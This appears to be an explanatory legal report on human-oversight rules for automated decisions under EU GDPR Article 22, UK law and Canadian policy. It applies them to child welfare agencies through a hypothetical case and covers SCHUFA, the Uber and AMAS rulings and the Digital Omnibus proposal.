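# Legal requirements for human oversight of automated decisions in the EU, the UK and Canada, and their application to child welfare agencies

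## Automated decisions, human review and the bodies bound by the rules

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or helps to make. Public bodies and companies use such software to award benefits, price insurance, shortlist job applicants and sort reports about children at risk. In the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada, legislation or government policy sometimes requires a human to take part in the decision or to review it afterwards. The term "human oversight" covers both arrangements, as well as the work of people who monitor a running system and can stop it.

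Most of the EU and UK rules concern significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. They mostly apply only if the decision is also solely automated, meaning that no human took a meaningful part in it. The Canadian federal government's rules for its own departments also cover software that only assists an official.

A child welfare agency is a public or publicly mandated body that receives reports about children, assesses families and arranges help or care. Its decisions can lead to a family being investigated or a child living away from home. Staff often have to make these decisions quickly, with incomplete information, about people who did not ask for the service.

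### The decisions in a child welfare case

Agencies differ in name and powers, but a case tends to pass through the same decisions everywhere. *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026), statutory guidance for local authorities and their partners, describes these decisions in detail for England. On its *Working together to safeguard children* web page, the Department for Education tells them to follow the guidance unless they have a good reason not to.

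Suppose a teacher reports a concern about Maya, aged six, who has come to school hungry for two weeks and has a bruise she will not explain. Her mother is raising her alone and takes medication for depression.

The agency must either accept or close this report, which is called a referral. In England a supervisor or manager with a social work qualification decides on the next step within one working day. English authorities judged that 37.9% of referrals in 2017–18 needed no service, according to government figures cited by the social policy scholar Eileen Munro in *Predictive analytics in child protection* (2019). If the supervisor accepts Maya's referral, a lead practitioner assesses her needs by seeing her, talking to her and her mother, and gathering information from her school and doctor. The practitioner should finish the assessment within 45 working days of the referral. One purpose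 is to establish whether Maya is a "child in need" under section 17 of the Children Act 1989, roughly a disabled child or one whose health or development will suffer without services.

An investigation is a more serious step. Under section 47 of the same Act, a local authority must make enquiries if it reasonably suspects that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The bruise might raise that suspicion on the first day or only after a home visit, and practitioners may arrange support for Maya's mother before the assessment ends, so the stages do not always happen in order.

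If help at home does not keep Maya safe, the agency can apply to a court for an order that allows it to remove her. The agency decides whether to apply and what evidence to present, and the court then decides whether to grant the order. In an emergency the police can take a child to safety before any hearing, and some children enter care without an order because nobody can look after them. The agency then has to place the child with relatives, foster carers or a children's home, and write a care plan.

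### Where software enters

The simplest software applies a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as forwarding any referral from outside the area to the neighbouring authority. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, does not regard every such output as a decision by the system. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept. The machine that rejects a card only carries out the business's choice. The ICO reserves "decision" for outcomes that involve some evaluation of personal information, such as when software weighs a child's attendance and her mother's history and concludes that the risk is low.

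That conclusion would be a risk score, a number or category that predicts an outcome for a person or family. Munro describes how developers build such tools by linking family members' records from health, education, police, income and housing databases and searching them for patterns. The difficulty is that serious harm is uncommon, and a tool that looks accurate can still be wrong about most of the families it flags. In Munro's worked example, 10 families in every 100 are abusive, and the tool correctly flags 90% of those and correctly clears 80% of the rest. It therefore flags 9 abusive families and 18 others:

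chance that a flagged family is abusive = 9 ÷ (9 + 18) = 1/3

If Maya's family came from that population, a "high" score would be wrong two times in three. A high score is right more often when an agency scores only families it already has reason to worry about. If 40 families in 100 were abusive, the same tool would be right about three flagged families in four. Munro points out that agencies also learn little from their mistakes, since once a child has gone into care because of a prediction, nobody can find out whether the harm would have happened.

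A ranking puts cases in order, often by risk score. If staff can read forty referrals a day and Maya's is ranked sixtieth, the software has decided that she waits until tomorrow. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a hospital system sorts incoming patients by predicted urgency. The ICO treats that triage as automated decision-making under the UK rules if no human takes a meaningful part.

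Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a study for the Department for Education, describes software that transcribes conversations and drafts notes, referrals, reports and care plans. The ICO considers that in most cases a meeting summary will not have a significant effect on anyone. That may not hold for child welfare files, because later decision-makers rely on them. If the software records that Maya's bruise came from a fall, when her mother said she did not know the cause, the mistake can pass from the note into the assessment and then to the court.

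The table shows where each kind of software could be used in a case. Agencies do not necessarily use software in all of these ways.

| Decision | Software that could enter |
|---|---|
| Accept or close the referral | A fixed rule routes it, a risk score rates it, or a ranking sets its place in the queue |
| Assess the child and family | A transcription tool writes up the home visit; a search tool summarises old records |
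| Investigate | A new risk score, using police or health records, suggests that enquiries should start |
| Offer services | A fixed rule tests eligibility; a ranking orders the waiting list |
| Apply to a court | A drafting tool prepares a chronology from the case notes |
| Place the child | A ranking matches the child with available carers |

Drafting tools are now common in England. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey answered by 110 of 151 local authorities. Of the respondents, 79% were using AI in children's services. Among the authorities using AI, 95% used Microsoft Copilot and 53% used Magic Notes, a product designed for social work. Only 16% of all respondents had software that carries out routine rule-based tasks in their case management systems.

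The extent of risk scoring is much less clear. Munro listed a London tool as in use in 2019, along with tools that New Zealand and Illinois had dropped over doubts about accuracy or ethics. In the Local Government Association's survey, a third of authorities had staff who used statistical analysis on children's services data. This suggests that few build predictive tools themselves, though they could still buy one. The Department for Education acknowledged in *AI & technology in children’s social care* (2026), a call for evidence that opened in March, that it had limited information on how authorities use these technologies.

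### Involvement, intervention and supervision

Human involvement is a human's part in making a decision, before it takes effect. If that involvement is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated. Human intervention, in EU and UK data protection law, is a remedy that lets a person obtain a human review of a solely automated decision already made about them. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns organisations not to confuse the two, because they have different legal functions.

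In Maya's case, involvement means that the supervisor reads both the teacher's report and the score, and has the authority to depart from the score, before anyone closes or accepts the referral. Intervention would matter if software alone had refused the family a support service. Maya's mother could then ask for a review by a person with the power to change the refusal. The remedy is weaker where software wrongly closes a referral, because the error harms Maya, who is six and probably does not know that the referral existed, and her mother may be glad to see it closed.

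Supervision concerns the system as a whole. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, separates the two roles in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Some controls are for staff who use a system's output, and others are for operators who supervise the system and can override its decisions or halt it. An operator who noticed that scores for single mothers rose sharply after a software update might switch the tool off. This would protect later families, but it would not give Maya's mother a review of her own case. Spot checks have the same limitation. The ICO does not accept them as involvement, because some decisions go unchecked, or as intervention, because the affected person does not initiate them.

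Terminology varies across the sources of law. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London Councils, notes that an explanatory recital to the UK GDPR (the General Data Protection Regulation as it applies in the UK) defines "solely" automated as "without any human intervention", where the ICO would now use "involvement". Canada's federal directive also uses "human intervention" in a wider sense that includes a human's part in making the original decision.

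The presence of a human also does not prove that the human made the decision. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a tool that Durham police introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. The EDPS offers this as design advice and expressly does not interpret the law.

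### Personal data and the people affected

The main EU and UK rules on automated decisions are part of data protection law and use its terms. Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable living person, known as the data subject. The controller is the body that decides why and how personal data are used and is responsible for compliance. Maya's local authority would be the controller of her file, and a company that only hosts the file on the authority's behalf would be a processor.

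Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as health, behaviour or reliability. Maya's risk score is an example. Shoosmiths observe that, strictly speaking, profiling comes before the decision and informs it. However, the score can in effect become the decision if staff simply act on it.

Special category data receive stricter protection than other personal data. They include data on health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. Information about the mother's depression is special category data, and nearly all child welfare files probably contain some data of this kind.

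Maya and her mother are both data subjects, and the agency's decisions affect them both. A score for "the family" evaluates the mother's conduct and predicts Maya's future. Their interests may conflict. For example, an explanation that helps the mother challenge the score could reveal what Maya told her teacher.

### The instruments and the bodies they bind

The EU GDPR and the AI Act are EU regulations, so they apply directly in every member state without national legislation. The EU GDPR, whose Article 22 deals with solely automated decisions, binds public and private controllers. The AI Act binds providers, which develop or market AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those in categories the Act lists.

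The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, and Parliament has since amended it by statute. Articles 22A to 22D now govern solely automated decisions in the UK and took effect on 5 February 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). The regulator, the ICO, explains how it reads these articles in guidance that does not have the force of statute. The version of 31 March 2026 is a draft. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final text later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice.

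Police officers who work on a child protection case may come under different provisions. The Data Protection Act 2018 has separate rules for law enforcement (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018). These rules use the same test of meaningful human involvement, but count a decision as significant only if it affects the person adversely.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the federal administration. It binds federal departments and agencies but not the provinces, which are responsible for most child welfare. A parent in Toronto or Vancouver therefore has to rely on provincial statutes on child protection and on public bodies' use of personal information.

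| Instrument | Kind | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Directly binding regulation | Controllers, including child protection authorities |
| EU AI Act | Directly binding regulation | Providers and deployers of AI systems, public or private |
| UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Domestic legislation | Controllers across the UK, with separate rules for law enforcement |
| ICO guidance | Regulator's reading of the law | Nobody in the way that statute binds, though ICO enforces the underlying law |
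| Canada's federal directive | Government policy | Federal departments and agencies |
| Canadian provincial statutes | Provincial legislation | Ministries, mandated agencies and other bodies that each statute names |

The bodies that run child protection vary even within one country. Local authorities run it in England, Scotland and Wales, while health and social care trusts run it in Northern Ireland. In Canada, some provinces provide the service through a ministry, but Ontario assigns it to children's aid societies, which are non-profit corporations outside the civil service. Indigenous governing bodies can also make and administer their own child welfare laws under a 2019 federal statute.

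Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta have central child protection authorities, according to *Mapping Child Protection Systems in the EU* (2024), a survey by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). Bulgaria, Germany, Estonia, Portugal and Romania assign child protection to local or municipal authorities, and most other member states divide it between regional and local bodies. Most member states also allow these authorities to outsource services to charities or companies. The organisation that uses the software may then be different from the authority responsible for the child, and which of them is the controller depends on who determines how the data is used.

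## What Article 22 of the EU GDPR forbids, permits and guarantees

Article 22 is the main rule on solely automated decisions in the EU GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It forbids such decisions if they are significant, with three exceptions. People affected by a decision made under an exception are entitled to safeguards, and stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special category data.

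### The rule, the exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, including those that rely on profiling, if they have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the final authority on the meaning of EU law, interpreted "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a case about credit scores. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, so a child welfare agency whose social workers make every decision themselves still needs a legal basis for using a family's data and must keep the data accurate.

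Under the exceptions in paragraph 2, a controller may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the data subject has explicitly consented.

The EU's data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). In their view, a controller cannot use the contract exception if another effective method would intrude less on privacy. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist.

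Child welfare agencies can rarely use the contract exception, because their investigations do not rest on a contract with the family. Consent is also a weak basis. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent given to a public authority is unlikely to be free, because the two sides are so unequal. A mother may consent, for example, because she fears that a refusal will count against her. In practice, an agency that wants to take solely automated decisions needs a law that authorises them.

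Paragraph 3 requires the controller to provide safeguards, but only for decisions under the contract and consent exceptions. The person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. According to the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should examine all the relevant data, including anything new the person supplies. If a law authorises the decision, that law has to provide the safeguards.

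| Exception | Where the safeguards come from | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a contract | The controller, under paragraph 3 | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a chance to contest |
| Authorised by law | The authorising law, under paragraph 2(b) | "Suitable measures", which the Court reads as including the same three rights |
| Explicit consent | The controller, under paragraph 3 | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, a chance to contest |

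Paragraph 4 narrows all the exceptions if the decision uses special category data. The controller then needs suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in EU or national law. Agencies therefore cannot base such a decision on Article 9(2)(h), which otherwise permits the use of health data to provide health or social care. If software refused a family a service partly because of the mother's depression, a general power to provide social care would not make the decision lawful.

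Deleting the health entries might not prevent paragraph 4 from applying, because the remaining data could still reveal the mother's illness. In a Lithuanian case about public declarations of interests (C-184/20, August 2022), the Court held that information counts as special category data if it reveals a protected characteristic indirectly. For example, a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation.

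### The 1995 directive

Article 22 developed from Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. When the European Commission explained its draft of that directive in 1992, it expressed concern that decision-makers would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and abandon their own responsibility, a problem researchers now call automation bias.

Article 15 was narrower than Article 22, covering only processing intended to evaluate aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness, reliability, conduct or performance at work. It had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law but none for consent, and it set no special conditions for sensitive data. Its safeguards were also weaker. A company that gave a customer the contract they had asked for did not have to provide any safeguards, and otherwise it could be enough to let the customer put their point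 of view. The GDPR added the right to human intervention.

Because a directive takes effect through national legislation, member states could implement Article 15 differently. Germany prohibited the decisions outright. The UK's Data Protection Act 1998 instead let people send a written notice requiring a controller not to take such decisions about them.

### A prohibition or a right to object

The GDPR kept the phrase "right not to be subject to", so it remained uncertain whether paragraph 1 prohibits solely automated decisions or gives people a right that they have to exercise. *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021), by the legal scholar Luca Tosoni, argues for the second reading. The text offers some support for this. Article 22 appears in the chapter on data subjects' rights, whereas the EU's parallel directive on police data, adopted the same day, expressly tells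 member states to prohibit solely automated decisions.

The data protection authorities took the opposite view in their 2018 guidelines, that Article 22 prohibits these decisions even if nobody objects, and the article's structure supports this. A controller would hardly need explicit consent for a decision that was lawful until somebody objected. The right to human intervention would also add little if people could stop the automated decision simply by objecting.

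The Court of Justice settled the question in *SCHUFA*, holding that Article 22(1) lays down a prohibition in principle, which can be breached even if the affected person does not invoke it.

In child welfare, a mere right to object would allow an agency to let software close referrals until a family complained, and a six-year-old like Maya would never complain. Under a prohibition, the agency needs a valid exception before the software makes its first decision, and the regulator can intervene without a complaint.

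A breach can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber. Each member state decides whether regulators may fine public authorities, but a regulator can order any controller to stop unlawful processing.

### Which effects are serious enough

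A decision has legal effects if it changes a person's rights or legal status. The examples in the 2018 guidelines are cancelling a contract, refusing a social benefit that the law grants and denying citizenship. If the law entitles Maya's family to a support service, refusing it would have legal effects.

The GDPR does not define a "similarly significant" effect, but Recital 71 gives two examples, online recruitment without any human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The guidelines suggest asking whether the decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect would be long-lasting or permanent, and whether the decision could exclude or discriminate against them. They add that a decision with little effect on most people may significantly affect someone vulnerable.

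Opening a child protection investigation probably meets this test, even before any court case, because officials may question the child and visit the home. Closing a referral is harder to classify because nothing visible happens to the family, but Article 22 does not require a decision to impose a burden, and a child left in danger because software closed her case is seriously affected. A ranking that delays the reading of a referral by several weeks could also have a significant effect, though a delay of an hour may not.

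Recital 71 also states that a solely automated measure with significant effects "should not concern a child", but Article 22 has no such rule. Recitals explain the purpose of EU legislation, but the Court held in *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998) that they have no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the provisions themselves. An agency therefore does not break the law merely by acting against the recital.

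The data protection authorities drew the same conclusion in 2018. They advise that, as a general rule, controllers should not rely on the exceptions for decisions about children, but accept that such decisions may sometimes be necessary, for instance to protect a child's welfare. A child welfare agency could claim this purpose for almost all its decisions, but the guidelines do not create a new exception, and they still require safeguards suitable for children. An agency without an authorising law therefore could not justify such decisions just by showing that they were meant to protect children.

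### What an authorising law must contain

A law that authorises a solely automated decision must also protect the people it affects. Recital 71 refers to decisions that the law "expressly" authorises, so a statute that only requires an agency to assess children at risk is a doubtful basis for handing the assessment to software.

Article 22 requires the law to contain "suitable measures" without listing them. The right to human intervention in paragraph 3 covers only the contract and consent exceptions, so a legislature might have thought it could authorise automated decisions with no human review at all. *SCHUFA* closed this gap. The Court used recital 71 to interpret "suitable measures", which shows that a recital can have practical effects without being binding. The authorising law must require controllers to:

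- use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures;
- minimise the risk of errors and correct inaccuracies;
- keep the data secure and prevent discriminatory effects;
- let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

The law must also comply with the GDPR's general principles and its rules on legal bases, so a member state cannot use the exception to authorise profiling that would breach them.

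Since 2018, for example, the French data protection act has allowed public authorities to make individual administrative decisions by algorithm alone if the algorithm does not process special category data. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm, and must understand the system well enough to explain in detail how it was applied to their case. Authorities may not decide administrative appeals by algorithm alone.

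The French Constitutional Council reviewed the scheme in June 2018 and added that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. This would exclude a risk score that keeps learning from new cases unless officials approved each change. The ban on special category data is an even greater obstacle for child protection, because a useful assessment usually needs information about health or disability.

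Article 23 of the GDPR also lets legislatures restrict data subjects' rights, including those in Article 22, for purposes such as protecting the data subject or other people. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of fundamental rights, so it cannot serve as a general permission to automate decisions.

### The explanation a person can demand

People can contest a decision only if they know something about how the software reached it. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the phrase meant a general description of the system. The GDPR expressly mentions an explanation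 of the individual decision only in recital 71, which is not binding.

The Court of Justice took a broader view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her finances as inadequate. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

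An Austrian court found that the company had not given CK enough information. She then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but it refused because it believed the company had already complied. CK challenged the refusal in the Vienna administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to tell her.

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a right to an explanation. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result, so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor an account of every step in the calculation is enough. The controller must provide it even if the system is complex.

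The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a solely automated decision about Maya's family depended on a risk score, the agency might explain that the score would have been "medium" instead of "high" without two police visits to a previous address. Maya's mother could then point out that the police had come for a former tenant. A list of two hundred variables and their weights would be more complete but much less useful to her.

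If a controller believes that an explanation would disclose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that national legislation, such as an Austrian provision, cannot generally exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An agency therefore cannot refuse an explanation just because its software supplier regards the model as confidential.

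The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, so an agency cannot withhold all explanation from a parent just because a full explanation might reveal what the child said.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital legislation. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. They have not done so, and the current Article 22 remains in force.

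The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. It would replace the "right not to be subject to" a decision with a rule that a significant decision may be solely automated only if one of the three existing exceptions applies. The contract exception would also become wider, applying even if a human could take the same decision. A bank could then automate its loan refusals even if its staff could handle them.

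The Commission argued that its proposal would improve legal certainty. The new opening does this to some extent, because it states the prohibition more plainly than the current wording and is consistent with *SCHUFA*. But the proposal would also change the test for the contract exception. Data protection authorities currently ask whether any less intrusive method would work, which can include a decision by a human. Under the Commission's accompanying recital, a controller would have to choose the less intrusive option only among equally effective automated methods.

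European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, opposed the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions and the proposal an attempt to weaken it. The criticism applies more strongly to banks, insurers and employers than to child welfare agencies, which seldom make decisions under a contract with the family. The proposal would not have changed the exception that matters most to agencies, which covers decisions authorised by law.

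The Council's first draft, in February 2026, dropped the amendment to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this, but the second draft, in April, restored the amendment in a milder form. Several governments had asked for a text that preserved both the prohibition and the individual's right, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The second draft would leave the GDPR's exceptions unchanged and move the statement about contracts to a recital.

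The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, followed the same approach. It kept the right to human intervention and the restriction on special category data. Under this approach, Article 22 itself would change very little, and the reform would depend mainly on the recital. Courts might still give that recital considerable weight because it would interpret the word "necessary", which is already in the article. Article 22 has no corresponding word to support the sentence about children in recital 71.

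The governments' ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026, in document 14756/26 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). White's summary of the agreement, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22. Governments continued to negotiate between June and October, so the June draft shows the direction of their thinking on Article 22 but may differ from the agreed wording.

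Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the package, Rijo reports. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after Parliament settles its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The heads of state and government had called for an agreement by the end of 2026.

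## When human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22

Most cases under Article 22 depend on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. If a social worker takes a real part in deciding whether to investigate Maya's family, Article 22 neither requires a law authorising the decision nor gives her mother a right to human intervention. Agencies therefore have a good reason to involve a human, and much of the case law concerns how much that person has to do.

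### More than a token gesture

Under the 2018 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, a controller cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. The involvement must be meaningful. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect the controller to record how far humans are involved and at what stage.

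Under the guidelines, a decision is not solely automated, and so falls outside Article 22, if a human reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision (quoted in Zwenneblog, 2022, a set of Dutch lecture slides). A supervisor who sees only that Maya's referral scored "low" has no other factors to take into account, however much authority she has.

A reviewer who has only authority or only competence does not clearly meet the test. A temporary worker may have permission to overrule the software but not know which facts it leaves out, while an experienced social worker may spot a mistake but need a manager's approval to act on it.

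### The Uber and Ola drivers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether Uber's human reviews were genuine. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after concluding that they had committed fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the drivers received a notice without any personal contact and lost significant income. They asked Uber for information about the decisions. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed each case.

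On 24 February 2021, the district court ruled against Uber in a case that the company did not defend. Zwenneblog presents that ruling as an example of automated decision-making. In March, however, the court accepted Uber's account of a human review in the drivers' case. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found on the facts that the reviews were only a symbolic act, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports.

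This finding mattered because the drivers wanted an explanation. Metikoš (2023) notes that it was unclear whether Article 15(1)(h) covers every automated decision or only those within Article 22. Because the court had placed the deactivations within Article 22, the drivers qualified on either reading. The court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. Eurofound adds that a further ruling in October 2023 found that Uber had failed to comply.

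The court decided a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. Ola's drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way the company allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator. A second Uber case concerned the software that matches drivers with passengers and sets prices. The main dispute here was whether the effects on drivers were serious enough for Article 22 to apply. The court held that they were, and ordered both companies to explain how they used drivers' data. Software that ranks child protection referrals has more in common with ride allocation than with deactivation, because both involve many small choices that nobody announces.

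### How a score became a decision in SCHUFA

Uber both ran the software and employed the reviewers. In *SCHUFA* (*OQ v Land Hessen*, CJEU, 2023), a credit agency produced a score and a separate organisation, a lender, used it.

The German company SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay loans, based on comparisons with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the individual factors and their weights. It said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be a decision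 under Article 22.

The Court required a decision, solely automated processing and a sufficiently serious effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The processing was solely automated because software alone produced the score. The Court judged the score's effect by how lenders used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Lenders therefore drew "strongly" on the score, which played a "determining role", and the Court held that producing it was itself a decision with a significant effect.

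This reasoning changes the legal effect of human review. Under the 2018 guidelines, a loan officer who exercises her own judgment can keep the lender's decision from being solely automated. In *SCHUFA*, the decision was the score, which was produced before any loan officer opened the file, so her later review could not make the scoring less automated. Her review matters only as evidence of how much the score influences the lender's decision. If loan officers often depart from the score, it may not play a determining role.

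The Court also reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have taken a decision. The lender would have had to explain its refusal but generally would not have known how the score worked.

As a result, Article 22 prohibits a credit agency from producing such a score unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision on credit scoring was a valid authorising law, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

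The judgment gives no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) comments that it is not obvious that a credit score is a decision, and that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do. Other courts will have to establish the facts themselves, and a high rate of agreement between staff and software may not be conclusive. Suppose supervisors close 92 of every 100 low-scoring referrals. If colleagues who cannot see the scores would close 90 of them, the scores change very little, but if they would close only 60, the scores probably have a large influence on the decisions.

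### A score made and used within one agency

Child welfare agencies may calculate their own scores, so it matters whether *SCHUFA* applies when only one organisation is involved. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, considered this in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a case about the public employment service, the AMS. The AMS's Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) estimated how likely a jobseeker was to spend a given number of days in work within a set period. It used the person's age group, gender, country group, education, health impairments, caring responsibilities, occupation, work history and time registered with the service, as well as regional labour market conditions. It then grouped jobseekers by whether their prospects were high, medium or low.

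AMAS took no account of motivation, addiction, debt or housing. Advisers were supposed to discuss the result with the jobseeker, make the final assessment and record any disagreement. The group a jobseeker was placed in affected what help they could get. People with low prospects had access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

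In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from January 2021 unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but objected that the guidelines were not binding on the AMS and that some advisers might rely on the score alone. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It reasoned that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human involvement, and that the possibility of advisers routinely adopting the score did not affect whether the system itself was lawful.

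The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that ruling aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*. It held that calculating the score would be a decision under Article 22 if the score largely determined a jobseeker's group and so affected the person significantly. The advisers' final say did not prevent this, because the lender in *SCHUFA* also had the final say. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back for a new hearing.

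An agency could reasonably argue that *SCHUFA* should not be extended in this way, and that only its final decision counts as the decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice's answer refers to a credit agency and a third party that receives the score. The gap in protection that worried the Court is also much smaller within one agency, which is responsible for both the score and the final decision and can explain both.

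The opposing argument seems stronger. The Court's broad reading of "decision" does not depend on how many organisations take part, and an agency could otherwise avoid Article 22 by dividing one process between a scoring team and a deciding team. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof similarly reasoned that a purely formal separation between the score and the later decision does not take the score outside the prohibition. But its judgment does not bind courts in other member states, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point for the whole EU.

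The two views would often lead to the same outcome. If Maya's supervisor approves every score without reading the file, the agency's final decision is solely automated anyway. The two views differ when the supervisor reads the file properly but the score still largely determines what happens.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also distinguished permission to use data from permission to automate a decision. The employment service's statute was clear enough to let it use jobseekers' data, including health data, to assess their prospects, but it contained no provision authorising a solely automated decision. A child welfare agency's general duty to protect children might likewise allow it to calculate a risk score but not to make a decision based solely on that score.

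A more recent Austrian dispute concerns how close the link between a score and a decision must be. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a June case, the appellant argued that Article 15(1)(h) covers information about a specific decision under Article 22, and that it is not enough that the appellant might at some point have contributed to an automated decision about the person. The court's analysis again draws on *SCHUFA*.

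### The safeguards that satisfied the Austrian court

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025 (W256 2235360-1). This time it considered *SCHUFA* in detail, but found that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature" (PPC Land's translation). The table lists the safeguards the court relied on and possible equivalents in a child welfare agency.

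| Safeguard at the employment service | Possible equivalent in child welfare |
|---|---|
| Advisers interview each jobseeker before assessing their prospects | A social worker speaks to the teacher or the family before deciding on the referral |
| Training covers facts that the score leaves out, such as debt and housing | Training covers what the risk score leaves out, such as the child's own account |
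| Advisers may depart from the score, and sometimes must | Supervisors can accept a low-scoring referral without further approval |
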